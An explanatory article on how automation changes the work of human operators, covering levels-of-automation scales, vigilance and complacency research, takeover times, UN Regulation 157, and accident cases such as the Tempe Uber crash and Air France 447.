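# How automation changes the work of human operators of robots and AI systems

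## What operators do at different levels of automation

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do. It rarely removes the person altogether. Airliners still carry pilots, refineries still staff their control rooms, and programmers who use software agents to write code usually still decide whether to accept it. Each of these people is an operator, someone with a duty to direct, watch, assist or stop a machine while it works, whether aboard it or at a distance. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have tried for decades to describe how that duty changes as machines take on more work. They often use scales that run from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything.

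### From the brake pedal to supervision

In a car with no automation, a driver who brakes for a pedestrian sees someone step off the kerb, judges that their paths will cross, chooses to brake and presses the pedal. If the driver misses any of these steps, the car does not brake. A collision warning does some of the seeing and judging, but the driver still has to choose to brake and press the pedal. With automatic emergency braking, the car brakes by itself if the driver does nothing.

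At the next level, a system steers and controls speed for minutes at a time. It may well detect a pedestrian and brake, but it may also miss them, so the driver has to keep watching the road and act when the car does not. The driver is now the backup for the system, rather than the reverse. In a more capable car, the system handles the pedestrian entirely. The person may look away from the road but has to take over on request, for instance when a sensor fails. At the highest levels, the system is its own backup. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car has usually stopped.

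Somewhere along this path, driving became supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of controlling it continuously by hand. An experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s worked this way. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut, stored that position, and entered a short program: grip, turn half a circle, pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the steps; otherwise, the nut was free. The operator started the program and watched, and could take control at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The operator's job was to plan, give orders, monitor and intervene.

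Supervising an automated system is easier than controlling it manually during quiet periods. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from the same setting of remote manipulators. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, and they set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The original table runs to three pages. Later papers mostly use a shortened version, which goes roughly like this:

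1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
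10. It decides and acts without reference to the person.

The important difference is between level 5, where the system acts only if the operator approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. If the operator is distracted, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The speed of events also limits which levels a designer can use. A robot arm on the seabed can usually wait for an operator's decision, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a braking system that waited for approval or allowed a few seconds for a veto would brake too late to protect a pedestrian.

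The ten-level scale gives a task a single number, which mostly describes choosing and acting and covers little of the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. They graded the automation of each function separately, from low to high. In the pedestrian example, these functions are capturing the camera image, predicting that the paths will cross, choosing to brake, and applying the brakes.

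A system can rank high on one function and low on another. A forward-collision warning gathers and analyzes information well within its narrow field, but it doesn't decide what to do or apply the brakes. A semi-automated metro train has nearly the opposite profile. It controls its own speed and stops precisely at the platform, but the driver has to notice a person on the track. Both systems are "partly automated", yet their operators have very different jobs. The car's driver acts on the machine's information, while the train's driver supplies information the machine lacks. Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that automation changes human activity instead of merely replacing it.

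### The scales for roads and railways

Industries wanted something simpler for everyday use, and each built its own scale. SAE International, an engineering association, wrote the standard reference for cars, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. Its levels cover only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. They exclude automatic emergency braking, which intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together perform the whole driving task, even if only in stated conditions such as slow motorway traffic, and the standard calls them an automated driving system.

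The rail grades appear in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, which reproduces a table from the international standard. The regulator's table assigns acceleration and braking at grade 2 to staff, but Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* assigns them to the system and gives London's Victoria, Jubilee and Central lines as examples. The regulator's entry looks like a mistake, so the table below follows Railway News.

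| Level or grade | What the machine does | The operator's duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Road 0**, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Do all the driving |
| **Road 1**, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest, supervise, take over at once when needed |
| **Road 2**, partial | Steers and controls speed | Watch for hazards and respond to them, supervise, take over at once when needed |
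| **Road 3**, conditional | Does all the driving within stated conditions; requests a takeover in good time | No need to supervise; respond to a request, or to an obvious fault such as broken suspension |
| **Road 4**, high | Does all the driving within stated conditions and reaches a minimal risk condition unaided | None while the system is driving |
| **Road 5**, full | The same, wherever and whenever a typically skilled driver could manage | None while the system is driving |
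| **Rail 0**, on-sight | At most sets the points | Drive by eye, keeping a safe speed and distance from other trains |
| **Rail 1**, non-automated | Secures the route and the distance between trains; partly supervises speed | Drive, watch the track, work the doors, handle emergencies |
| **Rail 2**, semi-automated | Also controls speed and braking | Start the train, watch the track, work the doors, handle emergencies |
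| **Rail 3**, driverless | Also guards against hitting people and obstacles | Handle emergencies and, on some lines, the doors, without driving |
| **Rail 4**, unattended | Runs the train, doors included | None on board; control-room staff may share in handling emergencies |

The automation grades for trains do not match the levels for cars. A grade 3 train needs no one to watch the track, though staff still check the train's condition and deal with a fire. A Level 3 car still needs a person who can drive it.

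The largest change for the operator on the road scale comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 user may read a message while the car drives, as long as they can respond to a request to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver who does so is neglecting their duty to watch the road. At Level 4, the user no longer has to respond to such requests. The car may still alert its passenger that the motorway is about to end, but it must reach a safe stop by itself if the passenger is asleep.

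### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter set of terms, common in discussions of weapons and increasingly of software, sorts systems by whether a person can prevent an action. When a person is in the loop, the machine needs their consent to act. When a person is on the loop, the machine acts unless they stop it. When a person is out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene. On the ten-level scale, the person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, they learn of the action too late to prevent it, if they learn of it at all. The Pentagon classifies weapon autonomy in a similar way.

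These labels apply to individual decisions more than to whole machines. An unattended metro train sets off, brakes and opens its doors without human approval. But if its sensors detect an obstacle and stop it, the Office of Rail and Road expects it to remain stopped until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and how it was resolved, and has allowed the train to continue. Even at the highest grade of automation, then, a person is in the loop for that decision. Authority can also shift from the person to the machine. Under the road standard, a Level 2 system must disengage immediately at the driver's request, whereas a Level 4 system may delay doing so.

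"Out of the loop" also has an older meaning. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses the phrase for operators who perform worse because automation has reduced their involvement. These operators may have the authority and the controls to intervene, and so count as in the loop under the rules, but still not know what is going on. The study explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and so preserve their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening around the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

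### What the scales leave out

Critics mainly object that level scales describe how much the machine does but give little information about how the operator and the machine keep each other informed, how work passes between them, or whether either can predict what the other will do next. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The road standard explicitly supports the critics. Its levels describe the role that a designer expects each party to play, regardless of what they actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road is still "the driver". The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine it by measurement alone. A metro line's grade of automation does not always determine its staffing either. According to the Community of Metros, a group of metro operators that compare their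 performance, some lines capable of running unattended still carry attendants on every train.

A one-dimensional scale also implies that giving more to the machine leaves less for the person. Automatic emergency braking is a counterexample, because it adds a capable machine without taking anything away from the driver.

The scales are still useful. SAE International wanted common terms for lawmakers and engineers, and a level gives a usable answer to the question of whose job it was to watch the road. Whether people can do the job a level assigns them is a separate question, which a British psychologist raised long before anyone numbered the levels of driving automation.

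### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", to which they may have given little thought. She is most worried about two of these tasks, watching the automatic system to check that it is working and taking over when it is not.

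Operators need skill to take over from automation, and they lose it without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also need a mental picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in quickly has no such picture. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more than ordinary skill.

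Lisanne Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible for human operators. Citing laboratory work from 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if a plant uses a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

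Bainbridge recommended letting the machine shut itself down where that is cheap and simple. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in flight, she recommended giving operators some time at the controls each shift or regular practice in a simulator. As a result, the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied the idea to her own field, arguing that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

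Bainbridge's argument is persuasive, and engineers have repeated it for forty years, but she ran no experiment of her own. The studies she cited had mixed results. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots handling an aircraft emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, apparently because it freed them to think. She also assumed that the people monitoring automated systems at the time had once been manual operators and were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

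Her claims can still be tested. If she was right, people who only watch a system should miss more of its failures than people who run it, and they should miss a larger share as failures become rarer. Operators who rarely take control should also do it badly when they have to, and do it worse the longer they have gone without practice.

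## Watching a system that rarely fails

The laboratory work behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study missed radar signals. British airmen hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours, and the longer they watched, the more often they missed the submarines' faint blips.

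### The decline over a long watch

In a test Mackworth described in 1948, people watched a clock-like dial whose single hand moved in small, regular steps. Occasionally the hand made a double step, which they had to report. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review that applies this research to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

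These results are less dramatic than Bainbridge made them sound. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which reviews 75 years of experiments, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

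However, the three laboratories presented about 30 signals an hour, far more than the operator of a reliable machine would see. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer, so these curves may overestimate how well operators detect failures in machines that fail only a few times a year.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may see as well as before but want more certainty before they report anything. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such judgements, separates these explanations by counting false reports as well as correct ones. It measures sensitivity as

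d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals that the observer reports, F is the share of non-signals that the observer wrongly reports, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an observer starts by reporting 84% of signals and 2.3% of non-signals, so d′ is 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later, the observer reports only 69% of signals. If the false-report rate has also dropped, to 0.6%, d′ is still 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3, and the observer has only become more cautious. If the false-report rate has stayed at 2.3%, d′ has fallen to 2.5, and the observer has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

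Two studies applied this theory to long watches in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. *The vigilance decrement* also discusses a third explanation, that observers stop attending for a while because they look away, doze or daydream. During these lapses they report neither real signals nor false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of extra caution and lower sensitivity. The explanation matters in practice because a clearer display may help someone whose sensitivity has dropped but does little for someone who is looking at something else.

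### Complacency

People in vigilance experiments have to find every signal themselves, while an operator supervising automation has to catch only the few problems the machine misses. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied this kind of supervision with 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic system that watched four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted off centre. Usually, the system lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

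In one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants and 9 for others. In the other group, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the system was imperfect, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that the system missed. The group with constant reliability caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still did not catch up. The journal paper by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. It also reported that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

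Researchers call this complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. The experiment only partly supports that description, because it measured how many faults people missed, not how often they looked at the gauges. Someone told to concentrate on two other tasks might reasonably look less often.

The results also complicate the prediction that people miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. With constant reliability, participants did about equally badly whether the system missed two faults in ten minutes or seven. But even the better system failed 12 times an hour, so the experiment covered only a narrow range of very unreliable systems. The researchers suspected complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or above, but did not test that.

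### Rare faults and false alarms

If a machine develops a dangerous fault once in 1,000 hours, an operator who works eight-hour shifts will see one about every 125 shifts, or every six months at five shifts a week. If the faults come at random, more than a third of operators will see none in 125 shifts.

A warning seems the obvious answer. Suppose it catches every fault but also sounds falsely once an hour. The share of warnings that are real is then

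0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An operator who assumes that every warning is false will be right 99.9% of the time. If checking a warning takes a minute, the operator will spend nearly 17 hours on checks for each real fault. Even with only one false alarm in every 100 hours, ten of every eleven warnings would still be false.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making a warning less sensitive or by having the machine wait for stronger evidence, but the warning then misses more real faults or sounds later.

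### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked the results, and measured how closely the two rankings matched with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Tau ranges from −1, when the result fell with every step up in automation, to 1, when it rose with every step.

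| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally went with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. It also tended to go with lower workload, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation.

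These numbers measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how large the change was, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse. The analysis also treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which discards information from small experiments.

The most quoted finding is that the harm appears mainly when a machine goes beyond analysing information and starts to choose actions. Across the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The hypothesis is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team ran both.

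The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that data like these can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. The general trade-off is plausible, but a designer cannot use the analysis to predict how much worse a particular operator will do.

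### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

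| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
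| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

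The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded her previous positions whenever it reclassified her, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

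Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the pause began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to lessen the impact.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging, but the alert on Mill Avenue came far too late. The NTSB estimated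 that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The investigators called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This explanation matches the experiments only loosely, because Mackworth's observers missed signals while trying to watch, whereas she was breaking a company rule against using a phone. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber infrequently checked video from inside its cars and identified 18 operators who had broken the same rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

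Arizona later prosecuted the operator, but the NTSB also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing causes. The company had removed or neglected several safeguards:

- **Automatic braking.** Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.
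- **A second operator.** Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. This allowed it to run more cars.
- **Supervision.** A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at hers before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

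Combining the two jobs was a particularly poor choice because people in the complacency experiments supervised automation well when it was their only task. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second pause and monitored operators' attention in real time.

### Driver monitoring

Cars that steer and control their own speed but need constant supervision mostly check on the driver in one of two ways. Some measure the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. Others point a camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light to work at night, and start a timer when the head or eyes turn away from the road. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message. If the driver does not respond, it then sounds an alarm and may eventually slow down or stop assisting.

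The National Transportation Safety Board cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, and of a 2018 crash in Culver City, California. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers for more effective ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they were not.

Evidence on whether drivers pay less attention once a car begins to steer itself was mixed in the earlier studies described by Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not, and results on workload also differed. What drivers do with their spare attention seems to matter. An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that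 situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers took up other tasks.

Steering sensors are poor at detecting those other tasks. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel and hold a phone in the other, or hang a weight from the wheel to imitate a hand. Cameras are harder to fool, although a driver can cover the lens, and sunglasses may hide the eyes.

It can also be hard to tell what a driver is looking at. In Tempe, the operator's phone was below the tablet she used for work and out of the camera's view. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, and investigators needed the tablet's data and her video-streaming records to show that she had not.

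A reminder also has to come early enough for the operator to react. Investigators calculated that the Tempe operator had to brake hard no later than about two seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian, and she looked down six seconds before impact. An alarm set to sound after three seconds of looking away would have left her roughly one second to look up, recognise the danger and brake. A two-second limit would have left her about two seconds. But a shorter limit also triggers more alarms when drivers are only checking a mirror or the speedometer, and drivers who hear too many pointless alarms may learn to ignore them. The three-second alarm might have helped more by sounding earlier in the trip, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes were at least that long.

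The vigilance experiments offer some indirect evidence about which reminders help. *The vigilance decrement* reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also markedly reduced the decline. An alarm that sounds when a driver looks away from the road both interrupts the driver and gives feedback, so it should work better than a general instruction to stay alert. It will not help a driver who daydreams with their eyes on the road, because the camera will classify that driver as attentive.

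## Taking back control and keeping the skill to do it

A takeover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person during a task. When an alarm makes a driver look up, the takeover has only begun. The driver still has to work out what is wrong and respond within the time budget, which is the time between the request to take over and the point when it is too late to act.

### From the alert to stable control

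Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message, and roadworks close the lane ahead. The takeover goes roughly like this:

1. The car sounds a tone, and the driver notices it.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The phone goes down, hands go to the wheel and feet to the pedals.
4. The driver takes in the closed lane, the car's speed and the lorry coming up alongside.
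5. The driver chooses between braking and changing lanes.
6. The driver brakes or steers.
7. The car settles at a steady speed in a clear lane.

The steps overlap, and their order can change. In particular, hands can reach the wheel well before the driver has understood the scene.

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the request (or from the hazard, if the car makes no request) to the driver's first braking or steering. Many researchers count a 2-degree turn of the wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as that first action. Takeover time is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of steps 4 and 7. A driver who swerves without checking the next lane gets a shorter time than one who looks in the mirror first.

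### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took nearly 20 seconds.

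Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what causes delay, because other conditions stay the same:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
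| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Holding something delays a driver much more in taking back control than looking at something does, apparently because the driver has to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. Zhang and her co-authors concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices in cars that might make urgent requests to take over, and that a mounted screen could be safer. Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

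Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, because they use the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore depends on both how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they feel they need to. Making it as short as possible may be the wrong design goal, because in some experiments with short budgets, drivers reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

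Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews that suggested time budgets. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while the other says 10 seconds seems adequate. The meta-analysis rightly gives no figure of its own, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and the averages generally leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. The car also issued a takeover request in 486 of the 520 conditions, whereas in Tempe the operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

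### When nothing is urgent

Most takeovers in everyday use would be routine, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper, and took control when prompted. Without time pressure, they took considerably longer than drivers in earlier, more urgent experiments. Reading the newspaper made their response times even longer and more variable.

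*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla on English motorways. A recorded voice asked the drivers to resume control, and the researchers told them to do so only when they felt it was safe.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

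The simulator drivers took about a second and a half longer to take control than the Tesla drivers, but the use of a simulator may not explain all of that difference. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a central screen to take control, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake or steer. The Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and a safety driver beside them.

Both groups also had an unusual amount of practice, because the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Someone whose car has driven itself for two hours may well be slower. By contrast, the same paper cites Google's figure for its professional test drivers, who were there specifically to watch for failures and responded in 0.84 seconds on average across 272 failures on public roads.

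The slowest responses matter most to a designer, because a system that allows the median response time plus a small margin would still leave too little time for a driver who needs 25 seconds to take back control.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 130,000 / 3,600 ≈ 36.1 metres every second. The delays above become long distances at that speed:

| Delay | Distance covered |
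|---|---|
| 0.84 s (Google's test drivers) | 30 m |
| 2.72 s (mean in the meta-analysis) | 98 m |
| 4.56 s (simulator median, no urgency) | 165 m |
| 10 s | 361 m |
| 25.75 s (slowest in the simulator) | 930 m |

Ten seconds is also an important figure in *UN Regulation No. 157*, the international rules for automated lane keeping systems, which let drivers stop watching the road. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree common vehicle standards. It took effect in January 2021 for motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes.

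The regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a request that the driver take over. UNECE explains that when the car issues one, it must also suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in screens. It cannot do this for a phone or a newspaper. If the driver does not respond, the warning must intensify within four seconds. After at least ten seconds, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, though a severe fault can make it start sooner. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

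At 130 km/h, braking at that rate takes about nine seconds and

36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

so a driver who never responds travels 361 + 163 = 524 metres between the demand and the stop. If the demand concerns a motorway exit, this is no problem, because the car can read the exit from a map and ask early. A stray object on the road or a sudden downpour is different, because the car's sensors may not detect it from half a kilometre away. The car must therefore handle such events itself for at least ten seconds, including braking hard or swerving if a collision is imminent. A Level 3 car that relied on its driver in these moments would not really be a Level 3 car.

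The car would already have stopped by the time the slowest simulator driver took over. That is better than a crash, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard.

To prevent such cases, the regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and showing signs of being awake. If the driver responds to a demand to take over only by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is paying attention before it hands over control. This does not establish that the driver understands the situation.

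Few drivers have used systems that let them take their eyes off the road while the car drives. Mercedes-Benz introduced one in Germany in 2022 on its S-Class and EQS saloons, and BMW followed in 2024 with the 7 Series. Both were expensive options on large cars. Most cars on sale in 2026 that can steer themselves still require the driver to watch the road.

### Air France 447

Pilots in cruising flight usually have far more time than drivers to take back control, but Air France flight 447 was still lost after its pilots had to take over from the autopilot. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the speed readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight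 controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall. A stall is the loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

One of the co-pilots said almost immediately that he had the controls, which would count as excellent performance if measured by takeover time alone. But he then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled. A stall warning sounded, at one point continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but the three pilots never realized that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

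The aircraft was in level flight with both engines working, so the crew could safely have kept its attitude and thrust roughly where they were until the speed readings recovered, which took less than a minute. In its *Final Report* (2012), the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, described a chain of failures. The crew did not connect the missing speeds with the procedure for that problem, noticed late that the aircraft had left its flight path, and did not recognise the approaching stall. They never diagnosed the stall itself, so they never made the control inputs that could have ended it.

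The pilots had their hands on the controls at once, but they never completed the step of understanding what was happening. The stall warning made this harder. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

Surprise probably played a part as well. In *The unseen hand*, Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, tells Marchbank that drone pilots face the same risk when a monotonous flight suddenly turns into an emergency.

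The pilots had somewhat less than four minutes to act, since the aircraft stalled after about one minute, and recovery then required a decisive push on the controls and thousands of feet of altitude. Even so, one minute is six times as long as UN Regulation 157 gives a driver to take back control. More time helps people who know what to look for, but the two co-pilots had no training in hand-flying at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there.

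### What pilots forget

Bainbridge predicted that experts who monitor a process for long enough would handle it as novices do. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar idea with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the usual automation and then with less and less of it, and the researchers recorded significant errors in speed, altitude and course.

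The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand quite well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Without a map display, some pilots lost track of where they were or were unsure which navigational step came next. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments.

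These results suggest that Bainbridge overestimated how much operators' manual skills would decline but was right to worry about their cognitive skills. Research from the 1970s had found a similar pattern among pilots who took a break from flying. They mostly kept well-learned control skills, but their memory for procedures and their sense of where the aircraft was got much worse within months.

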